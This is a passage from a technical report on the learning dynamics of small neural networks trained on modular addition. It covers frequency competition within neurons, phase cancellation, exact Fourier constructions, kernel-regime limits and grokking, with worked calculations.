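### Why a small lead becomes a large one

Once the phases are aligned and A² = 2B², the equation for the output amplitude becomes

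dB/dt = 2pB².

Each frequency's relative growth rate, 2pB, is proportional to its size, B. If two frequencies start at 1.0 and 0.9, 1/B falls by the same amount for both in any given period, so the ratio between their sizes grows. Under ordinary exponential growth, that ratio would stay constant.

Suppose frequency 3 starts at 1.0 and frequency 5 at 0.9, so that 1/B starts at 1 and 1.111. When frequency 3 has grown tenfold, its value of 1/B has fallen by 0.9 to 0.1. For frequency 5, the same fall leaves 0.211, so its amplitude is 4.7. The last column shows the share of the neuron's power at frequency 3 if it has only these two frequencies (own calculation):

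| Growth of frequency 3 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Share of power at frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.9 | 55% |
| tenfold | 10 | 4.7 | 82% |
| hundredfold | 100 | 8.3 | 99% |

Under this law, the frequency-3 component would become infinite after a finite time, when the frequency-5 component had reached only 9. In a real network, the law stops holding before then because the logits become large and the predictions are no longer uniform.

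The example also shows why training should avoid neurons split evenly between two frequencies, even though the general theorems about margins can't rule out such neurons as endpoints. In the equations for early training, two aligned frequencies that are exactly tied stay tied, but any difference between them grows. Random starting weights almost never give an exact tie.

### Amplitude and phase as head starts

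He and colleagues call this race the lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency in a neuron starts with random amplitudes and a random mismatch. They state that if all frequencies start with the same amplitude κ, then with high probability the one with the smallest starting mismatch comes to dominate the neuron within a time of order log p/(pκ). They obtain this result by comparing solutions of the equations from different starting points.

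Equal amplitudes isolate the effect of the phases, and this effect is fairly weak unless the mismatch is large. The next table shows how long a frequency takes to reach runaway growth, compared with one that starts aligned at the same amplitudes (own calculation):

| Starting mismatch | Relative time to runaway growth |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 30° | 1.02 |
| 60° | 1.08 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 120° | 1.44 |
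| 150° | 1.97 |

At 179° the delay factor is between five and six, and it grows without limit as the mismatch approaches 180°.

The time is also inversely proportional to the starting amplitudes, so starting 10% lower makes it 11% longer. This delays a frequency about as much as starting 69° out of phase. With random initialization, the amplitudes differ by far more than 10%. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the 90th-percentile amplitude is 4.7 times the 10th-percentile amplitude (own calculation). The phases therefore mainly eliminate frequencies that start badly out of phase, and among the rest, the starting amplitudes should usually matter more.

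When all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch still wins, but the second-best can stay close for a long time, until both have grown a great deal. At p = 23 a neuron has 11 frequencies, and the two smallest mismatches are on average 15° and 30°. By the time the frequency that starts at 15° has grown tenfold, the one that starts at 30° has grown 8.5-fold. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown 35-fold (own calculation).

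### How long the race lasts

The smaller the starting amplitudes, the more the neurons can grow before the equations fail. In one simulation, He and colleagues use 512 neurons at p = 23 with starting amplitudes of 0.02. If all the neurons were aligned, spread evenly over the frequencies and grew sixfold together, the right logit would be about 1 above a typical wrong one. The right answer would then have a probability of roughly 0.11 instead of the uniform 0.04, so the approximation would already be poor. Hundredfold growth within the early stage would require starting amplitudes of about 0.0012 (own calculation).

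Sixfold growth is not enough to turn a 10% lead into a nearly pure cosine. With starting amplitudes around 0.02, early training can determine which frequency leads in a neuron, but removing most of the others depends partly on later training. Smaller starting weights lengthen the early stage and leave less of the other frequencies to remove later.

### What the theorems cover and what only simulations show

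All the theorems assume quadratic neurons, training on the full addition table, and gradient flow. One theorem shows that neurons that start with a single frequency keep it. It accounts for the error terms from non-uniform predictions, but covers training only until the weights reach a fixed multiple of their starting size. It also requires at least one neuron to stay well aligned throughout, which is likely when there are many neurons and the weights start small.

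The phase alignment theorem also assumes that each neuron starts with a single frequency and equal amplitudes, but it omits the error terms. Under these assumptions, alignment takes time of order 1/(pκ), so halving the starting weights doubles the time. By the time the mismatch has fallen to a small angle δ (in radians), the amplitudes have grown by a factor of order (sin D(0)/δ)^(1/3). The amplitudes therefore grow only about tenfold while the mismatch shrinks a thousandfold.

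None of these results covers an ordinary random start, in which each neuron has many frequencies with unequal amplitudes. The evidence for that case comes from simulations. He and colleagues varied a frequency's starting output amplitude and mismatch, then compared the amplitudes after 10,000 steps. The largest final amplitudes came from large starting amplitudes combined with small mismatches, as the equations predict. They also tracked all 11 frequencies in one neuron at p = 23. Frequency 7 started with the smallest mismatch and began to grow much faster than the other ten after about 1,000 steps.

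On the same web page, they conclude that the random starting weights determine the final trained network. This is true of any network trained by gradient flow on the full table, because nothing else in the training is random. The more interesting finding is that a few numbers for each frequency are enough to predict which frequency leads, but the equations support this only for the early stage of training.

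He et al. report that this runaway growth often makes training unstable in quadratic networks, because the few neurons with the best starting phases grow first and dominate the output while the others lag behind. The positive feedback that selects one frequency within a neuron therefore also favours some neurons over others. He et al. suggest normalised forms of gradient descent as a remedy.

### ReLU neurons

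For ReLU neurons, He and colleagues prove much less. They consider a single gradient step on a neuron whose weights are already pure cosines of frequency k, in the limit of large p. If the phases are aligned, the part of the gradient at frequency k points along the existing weights, so it increases their magnitude without changing their direction. The step also adds components at multiples of k, whose size falls off like 1/r² at the r-th multiple. A gradient step under ReLU therefore nearly preserves aligned cosines, but the proof doesn't show that random weights become aligned cosines.

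The printed result restricts the output weights to odd multiples of k. In the simulation, however, the input weights leak only to odd multiples, such as 3k and 5k, while the output weights also leak to 2k. Direct calculation agrees with the simulation (own calculation). The web page gives the leakage at 3k and 5k as 1/9 and 1/25 of the main strength, but the 1/r² rule leaves out constant factors that matter here. For large p, the push on the input weights is 3/5 as strong at 3k as at k, and 1/7 as strong at 5k (own calculation). A leakage larger than 1/9 also fits better with the ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues, where the strongest frequency had only about 90% of the power in most neurons.

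In simulations that start each ReLU neuron with one frequency, the phases align and then the amplitudes rise together, much as they do in quadratic neurons. Alignment took about 8,000 steps for the ReLU neurons and about 5,000 for the quadratic ones.

The race between frequencies must work differently in a ReLU neuron, however. Doubling the weights of a quadratic neuron quadruples its gradient, so larger weights grow faster relative to their size, whereas doubling the weights of a ReLU neuron only doubles its gradient and leaves the relative growth rate unchanged. If the frequencies in a ReLU neuron evolved separately, two aligned frequencies with starting amplitudes of 1.0 and 0.9 would keep that ratio. But a ReLU switches on or off according to the sum of all the frequencies, so the strongest one has the most influence on when the neuron is active. Any competition has to come from this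 interaction, which the quadratic equations don't contain (own calculation). ReLU networks still end up with one main frequency per neuron, but the quadratic race is at best an analogy for how this happens.

### Deriving the waves from the training data

Wang and colleagues object that the analysis by He and colleagues presupposes that waves are relevant to the task, because it starts with the weights written as sums of waves. They start with the training data instead. Their network has separate input vectors u and v and can use any activation function that is smooth near zero, which includes GELU but not ReLU.

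They show that for small weights, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through certain conditional probabilities, which they call probability signatures. The most important is the probability of each combination of second input and answer, given the first input. For example, at p = 5 with a = 1, the full table pairs b = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with the answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, each with probability 1/5. Apart from a constant factor and a correction for the mean weights, the push on u(1) is therefore

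(v(0)w(1) + v(1)w(2) + v(2)w(3) + v(3)w(4) + v(4)w(0)) / 5.

For a = 2, the same sum appears with w shifted by one more place. The signatures for the different values of a, written as matrices, are the shifts by 0 to p−1 places, divided by p. Their common eigenvectors are the waves, so writing the weights as sums of waves splits the equations into a separate set for each frequency. In each set, the coefficient of each of u, v and w grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two.

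The objection is only partly fair. Any weight vector can be written as a sum of waves, so He and colleagues assume nothing about the outcome by writing the weights this way, and they then calculate that the frequencies separate. Wang and colleagues add a way to find the right basis without knowing it beforehand. They tested it on bitwise XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. For XOR, the signatures have a different set of common eigenvectors, the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all equal in size and differ only in sign. In the network they trained, neurons that concentrated on a single Hadamard vector appeared and grew.

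Their equations also cover phase alignment with separate inputs. If the coefficients have sizes x, y and z and the mismatch is δ = α + β − γ, then

dδ/dt = −C sin δ · (yz/x + xz/y + xy/z),

where C is a positive constant. The bracket is positive, so δ moves towards zero, as D does when the inputs share their weights.

Weight decay enters these equations in a simple way. With a decay coefficient λ, the coefficients follow the same paths as they would without decay, except that they are multiplied by e^(−λt) and follow a slower clock,

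s = (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

This clock never passes C/λ. A frequency that would reach runaway growth before that point still does, and one that would need longer shrinks to zero. Weight decay leaves the order of the frequencies unchanged but sets a minimum starting weight for growth. If the three sizes are equal and the phases are aligned, each size x obeys dx/dt = Cx² − λx and grows only if it starts above λ/C (own calculation).

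The analysis predicts that this growth requires an activation function with a squared term in its expansion near zero. A linear function has no such term, and neither does tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about the origin. In experiments at p = 113, Wang and colleagues found that linear networks barely fitted the training data and tanh networks generalised very poorly, while quadratic networks generalised well with suitable weight decay. ReLU networks also did well, although the expansion doesn't apply to them.

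In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 GELU neurons on the full table at p = 7 and also ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these the equations gave the same frequency as training did. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the early terms determine which frequency becomes dominant, although it comes from only about 25 neurons in a very small task.

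### When some of the table is missing

The frequencies separate exactly only when the training set contains every input pair. Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to training on a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the addition table, with some labels random. For given weights, the gradient then equals the full-table term, reduced by the share of random labels, plus a sampling error that averages to zero over the possible training sets. Their bound on the variance of this error shrinks as ρ approaches 1 and the share of random labels approaches zero. In experiments on 80% of the table, the full-table term pointed in nearly the same direction as the actual gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

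This only partly covers incomplete data. The average is over many possible training sets, but a network trains on just one, with the same pairs missing at every step, so the error doesn't average out during training. For activation functions with a nonzero slope at zero, such as GELU, part of the error is proportional to the weights, while the full-table term is proportional to their square. Smaller starting weights therefore make the error larger relative to the full-table term, although the rest of the theory depends on small weights.

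The error from missing pairs is largest relative to the full-table term at the start of training. In a quadratic network with random weights and clean labels, the error for an input weight is about 0.7 times as large as the full-table term when ρ = 0.8, and about 2.2 times as large when ρ = 0.3. Once the weights have become matching cosines, the full-table term is larger by a factor of √(p/2), which is 7.5 at p = 113, so the ratios fall to about 0.09 and 0.29 (own calculation). Missing pairs can therefore change which frequency gets ahead in a neuron, but they have much less effect on a cosine that has already formed.

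## How neurons divide the frequencies and phases among themselves

A quadratic neuron with perfect cosine weights cannot add correctly by itself. Its contribution to candidate c is a square multiplied by w(c). Because a square is never negative, the neuron gives its highest score to the candidate with the largest w(c), whatever the inputs are. At p = 23, that answer is right for 23 of the 529 input pairs (own calculation). A network can add correctly only because its neurons have their largest output weights at different candidates and the inputs determine how strongly each neuron contributes.

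### The wanted term and the unwanted ones

Take a neuron with one shared input vector, u(a) = A cos(ωa + α), and aligned output weights, w(c) = B cos(ωc + 2α), where ω = 2πk/p. For inputs a and b, the neuron squares the sum

u(a) + u(b) = 2A cos(ω(a−b)/2) cos(ω(a+b)/2 + α).

Multiplying the square by w(c) and expanding gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

A²B cos²(ω(a−b)/2) · [cos(ω(a+b−c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2α) + cos(ω(a+b+c) + 4α)].

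The first term in the bracket is the wave that peaks at the right answer, and it doesn't depend on the neuron's phase. Other neurons can cancel the second and third terms because those do depend on the phase. If several neurons share a frequency and have the same A²B, the second term cancels when their values of e^(2iα) sum to zero, and the third cancels when their values of e^(4iα) sum to zero.

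Three neurons are enough, with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. Here are their contributions for the inputs 3 and 5 at p = 23, with k = 1 and A = B = 1 (own calculation):

| Candidate c | Phase 0° | Phase 120° | Phase 240° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | −1.85 | −0.54 | −1.60 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.99 | −1.08 | 1.28 |
| **8** | −0.45 | 3.69 | −0.45 | **2.78** |
| 12 | −0.78 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 1.28 |
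| 16 | −0.26 | −2.40 | 1.06 | −1.60 |

Two of the three neurons lower the score of the right answer, 8, but the three outputs sum to a clean wave that peaks at 8. He et al. describe this as majority voting.

Using only one frequency still leaves two weaknesses. First, the candidates next to the right answer, 7 and 9, score 2.68, barely less than the right answer's 2.78. Second, the factor cos²(ω(a−b)/2) depends on the inputs, and no choice of phases removes it. For two inputs 11 apart, it shrinks the whole wave to 0.5% of its full size (own calculation).

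### False peaks at 2a and 2b

Adding more frequencies fixes both weaknesses, at a price. Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues gives the exact result for a network that meets three conditions: every frequency has the same number of neurons, N; every neuron has the same value of A²B, called h here; and the phases at each frequency cancel in the way just described. (The printed definition squares B instead of A and misplaces the sum over phases, but the expansion above shows what the proof needs.)

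For one frequency, the N neurons add up to Nh cos²(ω(a−b)/2) cos(ω(a+b−c)). The squared cosine equals ½ + ½cos(ω(a−b)), so this splits into three waves:

Nh · [½cos(ω(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a−c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b−c))].

Summed over all (p−1)/2 frequencies, a wave becomes a spike of height p/2 on a flat background of −½. The logit of c is therefore Nh/2 times

−1 + (p/2 if c = a + b) + (p/4 if c = 2a) + (p/4 if c = 2b), all mod p.

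The weak signal for some input pairs has turned into two false peaks, each half as high as the true one. At p = 23, the logits in units of Nh/2 are as follows (own calculation):

| Inputs | Right answer | False peaks | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 10.5 at c = 8 | 4.75 at c = 6 and c = 10 | −1 |
| 9 and 20 | 10.5 at c = 6 | 4.75 at c = 18 and c = 17 | −1 |
| 4 and 4 | 22 at c = 8 | none | −1 |

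When the inputs are equal, all three peaks fall on the right answer. Otherwise the right answer's logit exceeds the next largest by Nhp/8, and the softmax gives that answer a probability close to 1 if the weights are large enough. With 512 neurons at p = 23, an h of about 0.04 gives the right answer a probability of 99%. That corresponds to input weights that peak at 0.38 and output weights that peak at 0.27 (own calculation). The false peaks come from the shared input vector, and a network with separate, well-spread input phases doesn't have them.

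### What the trained networks look like

The ReLU network that He and colleagues trained at p = 23 comes close to these conditions. It uses all 11 frequencies, and its amplitudes differ little from neuron to neuron. In the frequency group they examined, the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. The averages of the cosines and sines of α, 2α, 3α and 4α are all close to zero, although the quadratic formula requires this only for 2α and 4α.

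To find out how much the spread matters, they also built networks of 128 equally strong quadratic neurons and restricted either the frequencies or the phases:

| Frequencies | Range of phases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| all 11 | 360° | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 | 360° | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 360° | 0.03 |
| 2 | 360° | 0.60 |
| 1 | 360° | 1.64 |
| all 11 | 288° | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| all 11 | 216° | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| all 11 | 144° | 0.002 |
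| all 11 | 72° | 4.82 |

The formula for the logits predicts a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the first row, close to the measured value. With phases confined to 72°, the network does worse than guessing, which would give a loss of 3.14. A range of 216° gives a lower loss than one of 288° because cancellation depends on 2α and 4α, and 2α completes a full circle when α covers half of one. A range of 216° is closer to a half circle than 288° is to a full one (own calculation).

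He et al. conclude that using all frequencies and phases is the most efficient choice. This conclusion assumes a fixed number of neurons of fixed size, so it doesn't contradict the earlier calculation in which weight decay favours fewer frequencies. In that calculation, the network could reduce its weight norm by using fewer neurons.

### Why the network survives a change of activation function

The spread of phases also explains why the trained network still worked when He and colleagues replaced its ReLUs with x² or |x|, but failed when they used x. They measured full accuracy with x⁴, x⁸, eˣ and a smooth function similar to the ReLU, but only 3.6% with x³.

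If two neurons of the same frequency have input phases 180° apart, their input weights are exactly opposite. Their output phases differ by 360°, so their output weights are the same. Their contributions therefore cancel if the activation function is odd, like x or x³, and add if it is even, like x² or |x|. When the phases cover the circle evenly, every neuron has such a partner, and only the even part of the activation function affects the logits (own calculation). A ReLU is ½x + ½|x|, so the trained network in effect uses ½|x|. The even part must also have the right sign, since −x² would rank the candidates in reverse order.

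Wang and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks with separate input vectors. If each neuron's two input phases are independent and uniformly random, and its output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The result holds for any nonzero frequencies, even if all the neurons share one.

### Why the phases end up spread out

Independent neurons produce the even spread of phases without coordination. In the equations for early training, a neuron's input phase α and output phase γ matter only through the mismatch D = 2α − γ. Adding an angle θ to α and 2θ to γ leaves D unchanged, so the phases follow the same path, shifted by those angles. If the starting phases are uniformly random, every final phase is therefore equally likely (own calculation).

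He and colleagues prove this in the mean-field limit, where the number of neurons goes to infinity and a probability distribution over neurons replaces the list of individual neurons. If the input and output phases start independent and uniform, the input phases remain uniform and each output phase ends at exactly twice its input phase. The proof uses the simplified early equations, without their error terms.

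Random phases cancel imperfectly in a finite network, but 512 neurons are more than enough at p = 23. With about 47 neurons per frequency, the imperfect cancellation adds noise to the gap between the right answer and a false peak, with a standard deviation of about 14% of the gap (own calculation).

Chance also spreads the neurons across the frequencies. Because of the renaming symmetry, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the 11 frequencies. If 512 neurons do so independently, about 47 learn each frequency, give or take 6 or 7, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible (own calculation).

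### Learning frequencies one after another

Neurons stop being independent once some of them are large enough to change the network's output. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes how learning then proceeds in stages. The theory covers two-layer networks that start from very small weights and minimise the squared error between their output and the target.

At any time, the theory divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. Training alternates between two steps:

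1. The active neurons stand still while each dormant neuron changes to increase its utility, which measures how well its output matches the remaining error. The first dormant neuron to reach a set size becomes active.
2. The active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them.

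For modular addition, the theory allows more general inputs than one-hot vectors. It takes any list x of p numbers and represents the residue a by x shifted a places. The target is x shifted a + b places. One-hot encoding is the special case where x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In that case, a neuron's utility at the start of training is its average margin, the same quantity that appears in the margin theorem and governs early training under cross-entropy (own calculation).

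With a general x, each frequency's share of the utility also contains the cube of the size of x's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. The neuron with the highest utility is an aligned cosine at the frequency where this coefficient is largest. Once at least six neurons at this frequency are active, they can fit that wave of the target exactly. The frequency then no longer contributes to the utility, and the remaining dormant neurons move to the frequency with the next largest coefficient.

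The paper's experiment uses p = 20 and an x made of three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. A quadratic network with 18 neurons learned the waves in that order, and a numerical simulation of the two-step theory closely matched the training. The theory's formula for the loss gives plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. The minimum waiting time for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the minimum wait eight times as long for a dormant neuron of a given size (own calculation).

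A neuron with pure frequency 3 is a local maximum of the utility, so the theorem's claim that the only local maxima are the cosines at the dominant frequency needs correcting. If such a neuron moves a small share ε of its squared length to frequency 1, it loses utility in proportion to ε and gains only in proportion to ε^(3/2) (own calculation). A neuron whose random start strongly favours a weaker frequency can therefore settle on it early. The order of learning can still hold, because such a neuron grows more slowly.

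The correction matters most for one-hot inputs, where all the coefficients have the same size. The encoding then favours no frequency, and the order of learning depends on the random starting weights. The theory predicts the order only when the encoding ranks the frequencies. Different neurons can settle on different frequencies at the same time, as in the account of He and colleagues. Without eightfold delays, the network should learn the frequencies close together in time, and at p = 23 each would lower the loss by the same 1/23 (own calculation).

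The theory also has gaps. The paper proves that the two-step process matches gradient flow, but only for a simple kind of linear network. For modular addition, its proof assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, whereas in the theory they activate one at a time.

### Exact solutions with four or six neurons per frequency

Neurons with random phases cancel the unwanted terms well only when there are many of them. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian asks how few neurons can cancel these terms exactly. He studies quadratic networks with separate input vectors, again with the squared error.

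Each unwanted term in a neuron's output then has its own combination of the input phases α and β. The term cancels if the corresponding complex numbers, such as e^(i(α+β)), sum to zero over the neurons. Tian shows that the loss depends on the weights only through such sums, which he calls sum potentials.

He then defines two ways of combining networks. Adding two networks puts their neurons side by side, which adds their sums. Multiplying them creates one neuron for every pair of neurons, one from each network, with the amplitudes multiplied and the phases added. The new network's sums are then products of the original networks' sums, because Σ xᵢyⱼ over all pairs equals (Σ xᵢ)(Σ yⱼ). If an unwanted term cancels in either network, it also cancels in their product.

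For example, take three neurons with α = β = 0°, 120° and 240°, and two neurons with α = 0° and β = 0° or 180°. In every neuron, the output phase is α + β. Neither set solves the task, but each removes the terms that the other leaves (own calculation):

| Unwanted term | Phase | Three neurons | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(ωc) | α + β | cancels | cancels |
| cos(ω(2a + c)) | 3α + β | cancels | cancels |
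| cos(ω(2b + c)) | α + 3β | cancels | cancels |
| cos(ω(2a − c)) | α − β | remains | cancels |
| cos(ω(2b − c)) | β − α | remains | cancels |
| cos(ω(a + b + c)) | 2α + 2β | cancels | remains |
| cos(ω(a − b + c)) | 2α | cancels | remains |
| cos(ω(b − a + c)) | 2β | cancels | remains |

The three neurons are the ones from the p = 23 example, and the terms they leave are the false peaks at 2a and 2b. Combining the two sets gives six neurons, one for each pairing of α = 0°, 120° or 240° with β = α or α + 180°. These six neurons cancel every unwanted term, and they are two fewer than the maximum-margin construction uses. Using one such set for each frequency gives an exact solution with 3(p−1) neurons, or 66 at p = 23.

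Tian also found sets of four neurons. Each set leaves behind a term that doesn't depend on the inputs, but a slightly altered six-neuron set at one frequency can compensate for the terms left by all the others. This reduces the total to 2p neurons, or 46 at p = 23. The alteration adds small amounts of other frequencies to some output weights, so the neurons in the six-neuron set are no longer pure cosines.

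In a network with 20 neurons trained at p = 7, six neurons ended up at each of the three frequencies. When Tian removed the part of the loss that penalises the terms in 2a and 2b, each frequency had three neurons, as the construction predicts.

He then trained 512-neuron networks on 90% of the table at p = 23, 71 and 127, with weight decay and five runs per modulus. Nearly every frequency ended up with four or six neurons. About 95% of these sets split into two factors that matched the theory, up to small errors. The main four-neuron type made up 47% of the sets that could be factored at p = 23 and 83% at p = 127.

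These networks use at most 66 neurons, four or six for each of 11 frequencies, whereas all 512 neurons in the ReLU network of He and colleagues had similar sizes. Weight decay is a likely reason, since it penalises a quadratic network for spreading a function over more neurons than it needs, and He and colleagues used none in their full-table runs. But the two experiments also differ in activation function and loss, so they don't isolate its effect. Tian's networks kept essentially all their frequencies despite weight decay, probably because squared error has a specific target for every logit, and any missing frequency leaves an error that might not matter under cross-entropy (own inference).

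The algebra also includes the lookup table, which is the product of two sets of p neurons. To explain why training avoids it, Tian proves that if an exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another network, a path of zero loss connects the larger solution to the smaller one. Weight decay can then favour the smaller one. But he leaves open whether such a path leads from the lookup table to a Fourier solution, so the theorem doesn't yet rule out the lookup table. It also doesn't explain why some Fourier solutions that the algebra allows never appeared in his experiments.

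### What the infinite-width limit can explain

Tian shows that in an infinitely wide network with random starting weights, the sums in a simplified version of his loss evolve independently at the start of training. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, develop this into a mean-field theory. They treat training as a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is a gradient flow on the distribution of neurons. They find that, under constraints such as group invariance, the flow separates into independent paths for sums like Tian's and the neurons lose degrees of freedom during training.

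At the start of training, a neuron's input and output phases can be any pair of angles, so they have two degrees of freedom. After alignment, the input phase determines the output phase, leaving one degree of freedom.

He and colleagues object that mean-field theories don't explain how frequencies compete inside individual neurons. The mean-field limit also can't explain why a network would use only some of the frequencies. When p is prime and the network trains on the full table, the renaming symmetry means that every nonzero frequency keeps the same share of the infinitely many neurons (own calculation). If a network trained on the full table ends up with only a few frequencies, chance differences between its finite number of neurons must have broken this symmetry.

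## Training on part of the addition table

Most of the proofs so far assume that the network trains on all p² input pairs. Grokking experiments hold some pairs out to test whether the network generalises beyond its training set. Missing pairs break the exact shift symmetry and let the frequencies in a neuron interfere with one another. They also make memorising an alternative solution, because a network can then fit its training pairs without being able to add.

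### How missing pairs mix the frequencies

On the full table, the sum of u(a)v(b)w(a + b) over all pairs (a, b) is zero when u, v and w are complex waves whose frequencies don't match. With one cell missing from the table for p = 7, each of these sums has absolute value 1, while the matching sums only fall from 49 to 48 (own calculation).

When a network trains on a random share ρ of the table's cells, an unmatched sum is typically √((1−ρ)/ρ)/p times as large as a matched one. For p = 113 and 30% of the table, that is 1.4% (own calculation). The missing pairs still have a large effect when the frequencies start competing, as calculated earlier, because random weights contain so many unmatched combinations.

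### When a lookup table has the larger margin

A lookup table for n training pairs needs only 2n neurons, and under the L2,3 norm its margin is inversely proportional to n. The cosine network from the margin theorem has the same logit gap on every pair, so removing pairs leaves its margin unchanged. The lookup table has the larger margin when n is below roughly √2 · p^(3/2), which is 13% of the addition table at p = 113.

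Ordinary weight decay penalises memorising more heavily, because memorising spreads the weights over many neurons. Under this penalty, a quadratic network that uses the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main transformer has a larger margin than a memorising network until the training set shrinks to about 5% of the table. Both results are this report's own calculations.

These figures come from comparing particular networks, and a better way of memorising could raise both thresholds. But the comparison shows that the theorem's cosine network doesn't have the largest margin on every training set.

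### Why fixed features fail

A network with large starting weights can fit its training pairs while its weights hardly change direction. It then behaves like a linear model, in which each weight's small change is multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that weight at the start of training. These slopes act as features that training doesn't alter. This is called the kernel regime, after kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with each training example using a measure of similarity called the kernel.

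Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a wide enough quadratic network can fit any consistent training labels in this regime, so it can memorise. They also prove a limit on how well it can generalise. Take any kernel method that chooses its kernel before training and treats all renamings of the residues alike. If it trains on a share ρ of the pairs, its average squared error over the whole table, divided by the error of a model that always outputs zero, is at least

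1 − 1/p − ρe^(2/(p−1)).

At p = 113 with 30% of the table, this is 0.686. A learner that memorised the training pairs exactly and gave every candidate 1/p on all other pairs would have an error of 0.694 (own calculation). Fixed features can therefore do only slightly better than memorising, and they reach a low error only after training on most of the table.

The proof represents an addition table as a list of p³ numbers, with a 1 for each correct triple (a, b, c) and a 0 for every other triple. A kernel method trained on n pairs can only output combinations of np fixed lists. Since the method treats all renamings alike, its expected error on the ordinary table equals its average error over all renamed tables. Apart from a constant part they share, the renamed tables spread evenly over (p−1)³ directions (own calculation). The np fixed lists cover at most a fraction np/(p−1)³ of these directions,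 or about n/p².

This bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. A model's outputs can be far from the target's 0s and 1s even when the right answer has the highest output. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that a similar limit holds for accuracy, but they don't prove it.

### Small weights need fewer pairs

Networks that leave the kernel regime can do better. Mohamadi and colleagues measure the size of a network by its largest absolute weight, because other researchers have linked this norm to Adam and AdamW. They study two versions of the task:

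- In the regression version, the network receives a triple (a, b, c) and should output p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise. Quadratic networks that fit the training triples with nearly the smallest possible norm generalise from slightly more than p² of the p³ triples, a share of about 1/p.
- In the usual classification version, networks with nearly the largest margin for this norm generalise from about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, a share of about p^(−1/3).

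Both results leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

The regression proof bounds how flexibly a network with m neurons and no weight above R can fit arbitrary labels. The bound on the test error, divided by the error of the all-zero model, is proportional to R⁶m²/n, where n is the number of training triples. Mohamadi and colleagues then construct an exact solution from cosines, with 8p neurons and no weight above 1. Substituting R = 1 and m = 8p makes the bound proportional to p²/n. Extra neurons do not loosen the bound, because splitting each neuron into r copies divides R⁶ by r² and multiplies m² by r² (own calculation).

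For classification, the proof depends on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the answers change. Noise of size σ in each weight changes the logits by about √m · σ³. With m proportional to p, the best margin is at least proportional to p, so σ can reach about p^(1/6) before the answers change. The network has on the order of p² weights, and the number of training pairs it needs is proportional to the number of weights divided by σ², which gives p^(5/3) (own calculation).

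The advantage grows slowly with p. Mohamadi and colleagues used 2p^(5/3) pairs in their classification experiments, which at p = 113 would be 41% of the table. The share would fall to 10% only at p = 8,000 (own calculation). The theorems don't establish which features a network learns. Any network with small enough weights generalises, whatever pattern those weights form, and the proofs use cosines only to show that such a network exists.

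The experiments support the idea that networks leave the kernel regime late. In two-layer networks and one-layer transformers, the slopes that serve as features hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights slowed training, but they also shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and in some runs removed it. A network that starts with small weights can't fit its training pairs without changing its weights a lot, so it learns features while fitting them.

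### From fixed features to a large margin

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) show in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that the timing of the switch depends on the size of the starting weights and on weight decay. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on 40% of the pairs at p = 97. The network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed close to chance. By ten million steps, that accuracy had jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights delayed the jump, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, until the decay was strong enough to ruin the fit.

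Their theory covers homogeneous networks that start with large weights, of size α, and train with a small weight decay λ. At first, the decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) at time t without changing their direction much. The output grows as a power of the weights' size, so while the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data, and the network stays in the kernel regime.

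The weights reach a size of about 1 at time t = (log α)/λ. From then on, they must change direction substantially for the network to fit the data. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still acts as a kernel classifier at time (1−c)(log α)/λ and has moved to a stationary point of the margin problem by time (1+c)(log α)/λ. The switch is therefore sharp when α is large.

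The modular addition run roughly fits this picture. With its step size of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every five million steps (own calculation), and the jump came between one and ten million steps. But the run is only an illustration, because the classification theorem assumes two classes and a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover this task or ReLU networks.

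A large margin doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. Lyu and colleagues construct a different task on which the early kernel solution generalises but the later one doesn't, so accuracy on new examples collapses late in training. For modular addition, it remains to be proved that achieving the largest margin on part of the table still requires cosines, and that training gets past stationary points with smaller margins.

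### Memorising with impure waves

He and colleagues studied what happens to the frequencies during grokking. They trained their p = 23 network on a random 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0, and divided training into three stages.

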